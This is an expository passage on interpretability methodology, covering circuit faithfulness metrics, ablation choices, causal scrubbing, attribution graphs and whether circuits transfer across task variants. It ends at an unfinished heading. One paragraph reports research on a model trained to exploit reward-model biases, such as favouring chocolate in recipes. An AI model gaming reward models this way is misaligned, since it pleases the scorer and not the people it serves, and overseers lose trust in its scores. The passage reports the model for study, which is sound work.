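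What a researcher can learn from ablating a head on the original prompts depends on how the head was chosen. Suppose that 7 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads each noticeably lower the logit difference when ablated on those prompts. If attention patterns were unrelated to these effects, a head chosen by its attention pattern would have a 7/144 chance, or about 5 per cent, of being one of the seven. A noticeable drop would then be fairly strong evidence that the pattern is connected to the answer. But a researcher who ablates all 144 heads and proposes a role for the one with the largest effect learns nothing by ablating it again on the same prompts.

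The same applies to a whole circuit selected by its ablation scores, whether by hand or by an algorithm. High faithfulness on those inputs mainly shows that the selection worked. A different intervention on the same inputs can still test the claim. For example, if the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John", ablating the S-inhibition heads should make the name movers attend to "John" more. A researcher who selected the heads only by their effect on the answer has not yet seen how this ablation changes the name movers' attention.

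Scoring a circuit on held-out prompts does not help if every prompt in the dataset shares the same flaw. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One neuron determines whether the model writes the masculine Spanish article "el". No example from that dataset can show whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. Ablating it on held-out examples would confirm only that it affects the article.

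Real experiments can have the same problem. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used separate prompts to find and score circuits, but all their prompts for the indirect object task had the names in the same order, as in "Mary, John, John". A circuit that copied the first name would have given the right answer on every held-out prompt, but the wrong answer on a prompt with the order "John, Mary, John". Patching in activations from a prompt with that order could expose such a circuit, but that prompt would be a new example.

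### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A part of the model is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when only that part can carry the relevant information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes four ways to test a circuit. Two test necessity and two test sufficiency, though the paper doesn't use those words. In the table, an altered prompt keeps the structure of the original but changes its answer, and restoring a component means setting it to its value on the original prompt.

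| Prompt | Intervention | Result if the circuit is right | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ablate the circuit | Performance collapses | Necessity |
| Altered | Restore everything except the circuit | Performance stays poor | Necessity |
| Original | Ablate everything except the circuit | Performance survives | Sufficiency |
| Altered | Restore the circuit | Performance returns | Sufficiency |

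Ablating everything outside the circuit on the original prompt is a stricter sufficiency test than restoring the circuit on an altered prompt. With restoration, information from the original prompt can leave the circuit and reach the answer through other connections. Ablation closes those routes, so it better tests whether the circuit can do the task alone.

A part can be sufficient without being necessary if another part can take over its role. For example, when Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers in the indirect object circuit, backup heads largely took over. This compensation is common. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports that it occurs on ordinary text even when researchers ablate a single head, though it is noisy and incomplete. Possibly 30 per cent of it comes from a normalisation step that rescales the activations, so a model can compensate without a dedicated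 component. A small drop in performance after an ablation therefore does not show that the model doesn't normally use the part.

A large drop is also ambiguous, because damaging a model can disrupt almost anything it does. An intervention is specific if it changes the behaviour in question and leaves others alone. To test this, researchers run the same ablation on other tasks. If ablating a supposed name mover head also stops GPT-2 Small from completing "The capital of France is", the head may do something more general than moving names. Researchers should also ablate comparable parts outside the circuit, as Shi and colleagues did with random circuits, to see how much damage any ablation of that size would do.

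Lee and colleagues argue that many proposed features of language models are not specific, because intervening on one changes several behaviours. The same intervention can also work on one input and fail on a similar one. Researchers can find these failures on the original examples if they look at more than the average change in one answer.

### Causal scrubbing

Most ablations test whether a part matters but reveal little about what it computes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022) describes a method for testing both. The method relies on the fact that a precise hypothesis implies that some internal values are interchangeable. If all that matters about a head's output is whether a name has occurred before, its output on one prompt should work equally well in any other prompt where the answer is the same.

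Their illustration is a model that receives three numbers and determines whether the first or the second is greater than 3. Under the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second and part D combines the results. The third number and part C do not matter. The test then works as follows:

1. Pick an input at random, such as (5, 6, 7). On this input, A, B and D should all represent "yes".
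2. Starting from the output and working backwards, give each important part its value on another random input for which it should represent the same thing. A can take its value from (8, 0, 4) because 8 is also greater than 3. B cannot, because 0 is not.
3. Repeat this for whatever feeds into each part. Since A should depend only on the first number, the other two numbers that reach it can come from any input.
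4. Give C its value on any input at all.
5. Run the model with all these replacements at once, repeat with many inputs, and compare the average performance with the original model's.

If the hypothesis is right, the replacements should hardly change the model's performance. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, so the test is harder to pass. Chan and colleagues saw this in a small model that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They made one claim about which three heads pass information to the output and two further claims about how those heads compute it. Testing the first claim with one of the others recovered 88 or 84 per cent of the model's performance, depending on which, but testing all three together recovered only 72 per cent. At 72 per cent, the scrubbed model had a higher loss than a model that gives every sequence the same probability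 of being balanced.

They also tested the standard account of induction heads. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies values from the positions that match best. In this account, the query and the value depend only on the token at their own position, while the key comes from a first-layer head that attends to the previous token. The key at "ley" therefore records that "urs" came before it, so it matches the query from the later "urs".

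The researchers scored this account on a scale where 0 per cent is the loss with the induction heads running on unrelated text (0.213) and 100 per cent is the original loss (0.160). Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90 per cent, the claim about keys 79 per cent and the claim about queries 51 per cent. Tested together, they recovered only 35 per cent (a loss of about 0.194). The researchers then revised the account four times.

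| Version | What the induction heads may depend on | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The standard account | 35% |
| Revision 1 | Also what the first-layer heads typically add from the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Revision 2 | For queries and keys, the last three tokens | 76% |
| Revision 3 | For queries and keys, also the full outputs of four first-layer heads | 91% |
| Revision 4 | As revision 2, but with three first-layer heads treated in the queries as if they always attended to the current token | 86% |

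They preferred the last version to the one that scored 91 per cent because it is more specific about what the first-layer heads do. This was sensible, since the hypothesis that everything in the model matters would score 100 per cent. A score is informative only if readers also know which replacements the hypothesis allowed.

The 35 per cent is stronger evidence than the 86 per cent. Other researchers had proposed the standard account beforehand, and it failed a test that it could have passed. By contrast, the Redwood researchers used the score to guide their revisions and paired each passage with the same unrelated text every time, so some of the improvement may come from fitting those pairs. Probably not all of it does, because they made only four revisions and had other grounds for them, such as earlier suggestions that induction heads match several tokens at once. Scoring the last version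 on new passages would show how much of the improvement was real.

Causal scrubbing can't separate two features that always occur together in the dataset, because they permit the same swaps. It would not distinguish "doctor" from "male" in the translation example. It can also make an incomplete hypothesis look more complete than it is. Suppose a model contains heads that suppress a rule of thumb where it would fail, but the dataset includes only cases where the rule works. Scrubbing those heads may then improve the model's performance, even though the hypothesis leaves them out.

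One of the researchers who developed causal scrubbing later questioned the percentages, writing "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He suggested judging explanations by whether people can use them, for example to construct inputs that fool the model. In a later review, one of the method's developers described its main contribution as negative results, which led Redwood Research to give up interpretability work within months. Another researcher replied that an account of how small models do modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the method. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) includes causal scrubbing in a more general theoretical framework, along with activation patching and circuit analysis.

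### How the ablation method changes the score

Wang and colleagues got a score of 87 per cent for the indirect object circuit by replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages. They left each of the circuit's heads intact only at the token positions where it was supposed to act. Miller and colleagues varied these choices on the same circuit. The score rose substantially when they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads. It fell when they used values from single prompts instead of averages, although the fall was not statistically significant when they ablated connections. It also fell when they did not distinguish between token positions.

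Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent and others below 0. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so the most appropriate test would ablate connections and distinguish between positions. The median score in that test was well over 100 per cent. If they had seen this score, they might have looked for parts missing from the circuit that suppress the answer.

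The circuit's score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100 per cent. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gives (75 + 200) / 2, or 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the same circuit with the second.

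In this example, the circuit scores 100 per cent by the first method without matching the model on either prompt. The real circuit's score also varies widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent, and it is consistently higher for one name order than for the other. Researchers can check for this on their original examples by reporting the spread and the worst cases along with the average.

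Miller and colleagues think no single ablation is always correct, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They show this with a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token. The third token is third in every input, so replacing the connection's value with its value from another input changes nothing. Replacing it with zero deletes information that the program needs. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under replacement from other inputs.

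Earlier researchers used a circuit identified by zero ablation as the correct answer when testing search methods that instead replaced values with those from other inputs, and the methods seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both and had every method search over connections, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. For the indirect object task, they suggest zero ablation for researchers who want to include the components that make the model output a name at all, and replacing values with averages for those who take that behaviour as given.

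A faithfulness score should come with a description of the ablation and preferably a reason for choosing it. The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared all used different procedures. Trying several procedures on the same prompts and reporting only the score closest to 100 per cent would be another search that weakens the test.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

A score that depends on the method might still rank circuits in the right order. In October 2026, Geng and colleagues reported testing this with four automatic methods for finding circuits (EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP). They ran each method on 14 tasks, with 30 random seeds per task and 100 discovery prompts per seed, which gave 1,680 circuits. They then used 100 other prompts to measure each circuit's faithfulness, defined as how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They used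 a further 100 to measure its behaviour, counting how often it gave the same answer as the full model or, on the greater-than task, a valid year.

They compared circuits of equal size that the same method had found for the same task. On four tasks with human-identified circuits, including indirect objects and greater-than, faithfulness preferred the circuit with worse held-out behaviour in the following share of pairs:

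| Search method | Pairs ranked wrongly | Average loss in behaviour when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

These mistakes were usually small, with the preferred circuit matching the model on only one or two fewer prompts in a hundred than the other circuit. The figures come from ablations that used values from other prompts. Across the four methods, these ablations ranked circuits wrongly 18.0 per cent of the time, compared with 27.6 per cent for ablations that used averages and 41.2 per cent for those that used zeros. Geng and colleagues always measured behaviour with values from other prompts, which may partly explain why faithfulness scores that used the same kind of replacement agreed best with the measured behaviour.

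Errors were larger for candidates built by exchanging parts of published circuits for parts from elsewhere in the model. On the greater-than task, zero ablation chose the worse of two such candidates in 53.4 per cent of pairs, and in those cases the chosen circuit's behaviour was worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points. No search method had selected these candidates, so the errors came from the scoring.

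Geng and colleagues argue that ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it, so one circuit may rank above another because it tolerates these unusual inputs better. They tested this on 100 pairs of circuits whose wrong ranking persisted on the test prompts, restoring some of the full model's values outside the circuits. They tried up to 50 sets of values for each pair, and for 96 pairs they found a single set that corrected the ranking on both the scoring prompts and the test prompts. This is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to the errors, although the restored values might also supply information the circuit could not have computed itself.

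The errors happened even though the discovery, scoring and test prompts were all separate. If a score measures the wrong thing, using fresh prompts from the same dataset won't fix it. Better held-out behaviour doesn't prove that a circuit is the right one either, because, as Geng and colleagues point out, a circuit can reproduce the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. They therefore claim to have found errors in ranking behaviour, not in identifying mechanisms.

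### When a patch opens a new pathway

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued that a patch can produce the expected answer through a pathway the model does not normally use, which they called an interpretability illusion. Their argument concerned patches that copy only the part of a layer's activations that lies along a chosen direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons. Distributed alignment search finds such directions by training them to produce the desired change in the answer.

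Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, restate the example at the centre of the dispute. A network copies a number from input to output through three hidden units. On input x, the units take the values x, 0 and x, and the output is

0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x

The output ignores the first unit, and the second is always 0, so in normal use the third unit does all the work.

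Suppose we run the network on the input 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, but only along an equal mixture of the first two units. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs and the second does not differ, so the patch adds 2 to each. This changes the three units from 1, 0 and 1 to 3, 2 and 1, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. We would expect this result if the first two units carried the number, but the patch changed the output through the second unit, which is 0 on every ordinary input.

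To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues split a direction into a part that affects the next layer and a part that does not, then patched along the first part alone. If most of the effect disappeared, they classed the original patch as an illusion. Wu and colleagues applied this test to the third unit, which everyone agrees is the real pathway. Patching the whole unit gives 5, but patching only the part that affects the output gives 1.8, or 20 per cent of the change, so the test wrongly classes the real pathway as an illusion.

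Wu and colleagues seem to be wrong that rescaling each part to a standard length, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, would make the apparent illusion larger. In this network, patching along the rescaled part gives 5, the full effect, for both the third unit and the misleading mixture. Without rescaling, the mixture gives 2.6, so it looks more genuine than the third unit. The test fails to pick out the real pathway either way, which supports Wu and colleagues' criticism of the test, though only in a network with a single output.

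Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". A network's activations on real inputs nearly always vary partly in ways that don't affect the next layer, so they regard these effects as ordinary facts about how networks represent information. They also found the evidence from language models weak. On the indirect object task, Makelov and colleagues had fitted directions in GPT-2 Small's MLP layers to represent which name came first. Patching along these directions changed the answer to the predicted name at most 4.2 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues got about the same result in the MLP layers, but 70 per cent when they patched the residual stream, which the layers read from and add to. They concluded that Makelov and colleagues had failed to find any relevant structure in the MLPs.

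Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts, so that patching along it changed the answer for one fact to the answer for the other, and then evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues also object to this experiment, because many directions could do this and the result fits a trivial mechanism that always returns the second answer. They recommend fitting directions on many examples and testing them on others.

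Both sides have a point, because they address different claims. The patch in the small network confirms the claim that changing the activations along a direction controls the output. The further claim that the network normally computes its output through the first two units is false, and the original inputs are enough to show this. Across the inputs 1 and 5, the first unit averages 3 and the second averages 0. Replacing both with their averages leaves the outputs at 1 and 5, so the network did not need the information in those units. Replacing the third unit with its average of 3 makes the output 3 for both inputs. A language model would seldom give such a clear result, since other parts may compensate for the ablation, but comparing ablations in this way is worthwhile whenever a patch works.

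## Whether the claim covers one prompt, one template or a whole task

An intervention on the original examples tests a mechanism claim only on inputs like those examples. Whether that is enough depends on the claim's scope, which is the set of inputs and models for which someone asserts it. Consider three claims about GPT-2 Small:

- On the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", it finds the answer by discarding the name that occurs twice.
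- It does this on every sentence that the 15 templates of Wang and colleagues can produce.
- It does this whenever it identifies an indirect object.

The claim about one prompt can be true even if the other two are false. No result on another prompt can contradict it, although it would be surprising if the model used the procedure on that prompt and nowhere else. Testing it requires interventions on the same prompt that nobody has tried. Testing the claim about the templates requires new sentences from those templates. Testing the claim about the whole task also requires passive sentences, sentences with three people and sentences that did not come from a template. None of the three claims covers other models.

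If a mechanism succeeds on 60 random template sentences in a row, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on at most about 5 per cent of sentences from those templates. If the templates represent a tenth of the sentences in which the task arises, the mechanism could still fail on up to 90.5 per cent of the whole task (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 100). For example, the description of BERT's neuron 221 as a detector of songs fitted questions from Quora but not passages from Wikipedia.

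### Attribution graphs

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, have published many claims about single prompts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. For each prompt they drew an attribution graph, which is a diagram of the steps leading from the words of the prompt to the model's next word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to construct one:

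1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. It does this with features, which are artificial neurons that are usually inactive and often stand for something a person can name. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million of them.
2. Run the prompt with these features in place of the MLPs. Keep each attention head's pattern as it was in the original model, and add a correction wherever the features give the wrong values.
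3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and remove those that contribute little.
4. Group features with related meanings by hand and label the groups.

The corrections make the result match the original model exactly on that prompt. They would do so however poor the features were, so the match is not evidence for the graph. Ameisen and colleagues accept that the match does not guarantee the same mechanism, and compare the corrected model to an approximation of a curve near one point. Without the corrections, their largest transcoder for a smaller model gave the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. The graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend where they do.

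One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut, perhaps a memorised connection between the two cities.

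To test this, Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those that prompt the model to name a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain why the model named California's capital, so this is strong evidence for an intermediate step on this prompt.

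The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, which left them less freedom to fit the labels to the results. However, the method guaranteed some of the agreement between the measured effects and the graph. An intervention holds the altered values in place up to a chosen layer, and before that layer its effects on other features must match the direct effects in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, which the method does not guarantee.

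"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" claims little beyond the prompts it studied. It calls its cases "existence proofs", meaning that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and the researchers suspect but cannot guarantee that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere. Their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as a biased sample. If they had tried 100 prompts, understood 25 and found an intermediate step in all 25, the share of all 100 with such a step could still be anywhere from 25 to 100 per cent.

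In a few cases, Lindsey and colleagues tested a mechanism beyond the prompt that suggested it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only on reaching the last word. Altering these features changed the ending only when the researchers did so at the line break. They then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases.

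This supports the general claim that the model can write towards a word that someone has placed at the line break, but it does not show how often the model plans without this help. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked the right features for the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

They also examined a feature from the sum 36 + 59 in other kinds of text. The feature seemed to respond to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements and in a journal citation. In the citation, the volume number (36) and the year before the journal's founding (1959) add up to the year of publication (1995). When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998. These texts look nothing like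 the original sum, so they are good evidence that the feature has the same function outside arithmetic prompts. But the researchers found the texts by searching for ones that activate the feature, so we can't tell from them what share of additions uses it.

A mechanism may also operate on a new prompt without being the main cause of the answer. In another case, Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that researchers had trained to satisfy known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One of these biases favours chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features for reward-model biases changed the answer to "vegetables", which suggests that these features were responsible. According to the graph, however, they contributed less than several other pathways, which were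 active in recipes that had nothing to do with chocolate.

Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on these methods to show that a model is safe. They would regard failing to find a dangerous mechanism as only slight evidence of safety, because they could easily have missed one.

### Circuits for a single question

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) also explain single answers, but they look for circuits in the original model instead of a replacement model. They found that the usual faithfulness formula is unstable on a single question. The formula divides by the difference between the model's performance on the question and on an altered version without the key information, and this difference can be very small.

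For one multiple-choice question about marketing, the model scored −0.04, the altered version −0.16 and the circuit 0.10. Here the score is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The usual formula gives (0.10 + 0.16) / (−0.04 + 0.16), or about 2.2. Wu and Barez instead measure how far the circuit is from the model in either direction:

score = 1 − min(|model − circuit| / |model − altered version|, 1)

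In this case the distance is 0.14 and the divisor is 0.12, so the circuit scores 0, which is more sensible because the circuit favours the right option and the model does not.

With this measure, they found circuits containing 1.3 per cent of a model's connections that recovered about 60 per cent of its performance on an average question from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Finding such circuits was difficult. On the indirect object task, they limited circuits in GPT-2 Small to 1,000 of its 32,491 connections. Circuits found from a single prompt recovered, on average, less than half of the model's performance on that prompt, while one circuit found from the whole dataset recovered about 65 per cent across the dataset. For one prompt, the search found no good circuit from the prompt itself but did find one from paraphrases of it.

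Wu and Barez blame the estimates of each connection's importance, which are noisy and ignore how connections work together. Their solution is best-of-N sampling, which produces several candidate circuits and keeps the one that scores best on the prompt. Because that score is used to choose the circuit, it can't also serve as a test of the circuit. It does show that a small set of connections *can* produce most of the answer. A researcher could test whether the model depends on those connections by ablating them and leaving everything else intact, provided that the result wasn't used to choose the circuit.

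### The indirect object circuit beyond its templates

The three-step procedure proposed for the indirect object task discards repeated names, so it should leave no answer when both names occur twice, as they can in sentences outside the templates. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small makes more errors on such sentences, but they did not run the circuit on them. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran it on 200 prompts of each kind in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

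One variant repeats the correct name by inserting "Mary was happy" just before John gives someone a drink. Another also inserts "Mary sat on a bench", so that "Mary" occurs three times. Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference | Original circuit's faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
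| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model did worse on the new prompts but still favoured "Mary". The circuit did much better than the model, although the circuit's procedure cannot solve these prompts. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation used to test the circuit, which replaces everything outside it with averages. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, the heads that detect repetition receive input from only one repeated name, the second "John". The ablation therefore removes the information that "Mary" also occurs again, so the circuit detects only the repetition of "John" and discards that name.

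For example, one S-inhibition head attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to the second "John" in the isolated circuit. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after their label for the second occurrence of the subject. Nobody could have noticed it on the original prompts, because "John" was the only repeated name.

Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the new prompts. All 26 heads from the original circuit mattered again, and the circuit needed no others. It did need 10 more connections to carry information from the second "Mary", and another 10 for the third. With these connections, its logit difference fell to 1.621 when "Mary" occurred twice and 0.974 when it occurred three times, or 77 and 79 per cent of the model's. These percentages are not an independent test, because the researchers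 chose the new connections partly for bringing the circuit closest to the model. The patching results separately support the idea that the heads suppress any repeated name, since they show the second "Mary" pushing the model away from the right answer.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is true of the heads, which do similar work on the new prompts, but not of the procedure, because "discard any name that occurs twice" does not explain how GPT-2 Small still arrives at "Mary". The researchers found part of an explanation in one of the previous token heads, which attends mostly to whichever name came first. Both the model and the extended circuit do better when that name is the correct one. The researchers left the rest to future work.

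### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

Rai and colleagues tested scope more broadly, in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used the indirect object task and three others:

- entity binding, in which the prompt lists the object in each box and the model names the object in one of them
- addition, as in "10 + 50 ="
- sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeating list of names.

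They wrote 32 variants of these tasks: 7 for indirect objects, 17 for entity binding, 5 for addition and 3 for sequence completion. Each changed the complexity, the wording or the vocabulary but kept the task. For example, a sentence might have three people instead of two, use the passive, or replace "Mary" with "Person X".

For each variant, they searched for a circuit on 600 prompts with EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of every connection at once from how the output responds to small changes. They kept the top 5 per cent of connections and scored the circuit on 200 other prompts. Then they paired variants that differed in one respect and ran each variant's circuit on the other's test prompts. They counted a failure if the transferred circuit scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than the choice of test prompts could explain. They excluded tasks that a model could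 not do reliably and one pair with unstable scores, which left 136 pairs.

| Task | Both circuits transferred | One transferred | Neither transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

So both circuits transferred in only 32 per cent of pairs. One of the largest failures involved lists of eight items in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On questions about the last item, the circuit found from first-item questions scored 0.27, while the circuit found from last-item questions scored 0.93. The paper's main text describes this as one circuit falling from 0.93 to 0.27, but in the full results the first-item circuit scored 0.80 on its own prompts, so it fell from 0.80 to 0.27.

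Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. The best supported is the change from names to letters in the indirect object task, where transfer failed in both directions in all three models. In GPT-2 Small, the imported circuits fell short by 27 and 13 percentage points, against a 4-point margin for sampling variation. Circuits found in GPT-2 Small by ablating each connection individually, which is slower but avoids estimates, also failed to transfer. They scored 0.62 where the variant's own circuit scored 0.90, and 0.65 where it scored 0.94. Other pairs are less certain, such as Qwen's circuit for the eighth item, which fell short by 5.9 points on questions about the fourth, with a margin of 5.3.

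The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two partly overlap. But the search can also produce a one-way result by finding a better circuit for one variant than for the other. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for active sentences that mention the subject first scored 0.85 on passive sentences, where the passive circuit itself scored only 0.52. On the active sentences, the passive circuit scored 0.72 against the active circuit's 0.85, which looks like a failure. When the researchers ablated connections individually, however, the passive circuit scored 0.98 on the active sentences, higher than the active circuit's 0.94. The failure therefore probably came from EAP-IG and not from the model. Wu and Barez, who also used EAP-IG, similarly found that a prompt's paraphrases led to better circuits than the prompt did.

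Another weakness of the criterion for transfer is that it treats a higher score as better even above 1, the score that matches the model's own performance. In Qwen, the circuit for the fourth item scored 1.35 on questions about the first item, where the native circuit scored 0.80. This counts as a successful transfer, although 1.35 is further from 1 than 0.80 is. Nainani and colleagues treated a score of 1.285 as a sign that something was wrong.

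The margin for sampling variation also covers only the choice of test prompts. A search on another 600 prompts from the same variant would find a somewhat different circuit. When Rai and colleagues searched on two separate halves of a variant's data, 58 per cent of the connections found in either circuit were in both. The overlap was 30 to 48 per cent for the seven pairs that failed in both directions, and would be about 3 per cent for random circuits. Running each half's circuit on the other half's test prompts would be a useful null control, because a change of task could not cause any failures there.

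One variant retests the result of Nainani and colleagues by adding a sentence such as "Mary was talking on the phone", so that both names occur twice. With individual ablation in GPT-2 Small, the circuit from the ordinary prompts scored 0.95 on these longer prompts, and the circuit from the longer prompts scored 0.92. Both scored 0.94 on the ordinary prompts. This agrees with the finding that the model reuses the same parts. These circuits do not limit a head to particular words in the sentence, which is probably why the ordinary circuit did not outperform the model this time. With EAP-IG, however, the circuit from the longer prompts scored only 0.55 on the ordinary prompts, while the ordinary circuit scored 0.73. Rai and colleagues also cite 2026 research by Franco and colleagues, who found multiple circuits for the indirect object task and recommend looking for prompt-specific circuits.

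### Two mechanisms in one circuit

Searching on a dataset that covers the whole task from the start can produce a circuit that combines separate mechanisms, as Rai and colleagues show. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. But a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, where the entity-binding circuit scored 0.60.

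Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28 per cent belonged to both specialised circuits, 15 per cent only to the addition circuit and 55 per cent only to the entity-binding circuit, so it seems to contain two mechanisms side by side. Someone who saw only the two high scores could easily conclude that Llama has one mechanism for both tasks. Mixed circuits don't always score high on both tasks. The one found with EAP, a cruder method than EAP-IG, scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

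Rai and colleagues propose estimating which connections matter for each prompt, grouping prompts with similar estimates, and then finding a circuit for each group. For all seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, this grouping mostly separated the two variants. The resulting circuits clearly divided the prompts between them for four of the seven pairs, while circuits from random groups showed a division for two. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

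They treat the groups as hypotheses, because the method assumes that the estimated importance of connections reflects the model's mechanism. This is a serious limitation, because with EAP, 17 of 59 circuits scored below 0.3 on the variant they came from. When such a circuit fails on another variant, we learn nothing about mechanisms, since the circuit did not explain its own variant either. With EAP-IG, every circuit scored above 0.3 on its own variant.

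### A second mechanism or a mistaken claim

When a proposed mechanism fails on new inputs, its defenders can reply that the claim was right about the original inputs and that the model handles the new ones differently. Models do sometimes use several mechanisms for one task. Rai and colleagues cite Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), who found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding where earlier work had identified a single circuit.

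The reply can also protect a claim that was never true. Suppose the researcher with ten prompts in the order Mary, John, John had decided that the attention head attends to the name that comes first. On the order John, Mary, John, the head attends to "Mary", so the rule fails. If the head attends to the name that occurs once, a single rule explains both orders, and "comes first" was wrong even about the original ten prompts. But the researcher could still say that the head follows the "comes first" rule when the answer comes first and another rule when the answer comes second, and this would fit all the results.

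A failed transfer should therefore make us less confident in the narrower claim too. Suppose we think there is a 60 per cent chance that a mechanism is correct for a template. If it is correct, it has a 50 per cent chance of also succeeding on passive sentences, and if it is incorrect, a 10 per cent chance. The probability that it is correct for the template but fails on passive sentences is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the probability that it is incorrect and fails is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If it fails, our confidence in the claim about the template should therefore fall from 60 per cent to 0.30 / 0.66, or about 45 per cent. A success would have raised it to 88 per cent.

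Other explanations also need checking. The circuit may lack parts that only the new inputs require, as the indirect object circuit lacked connections from the second "Mary". The search may have produced a poor circuit. The model may also be bad at the new version of the task. GPT-2 Small answered only 61 per cent of prompts with three people correctly, so there was less behaviour for a circuit to explain.

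Someone who claims a second mechanism exists should be able to identify and ablate it. If the two mechanisms are separate, ablating the original one should damage performance on the original prompts but leave it largely intact on the new ones, and ablating the second should do the opposite. If ablating the original mechanism damages performance on both, the model probably uses it for both kinds of prompt and the original account was incomplete. The test is less clear if other heads can compensate for the ablation, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 Small.

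### When to accept a narrower claim

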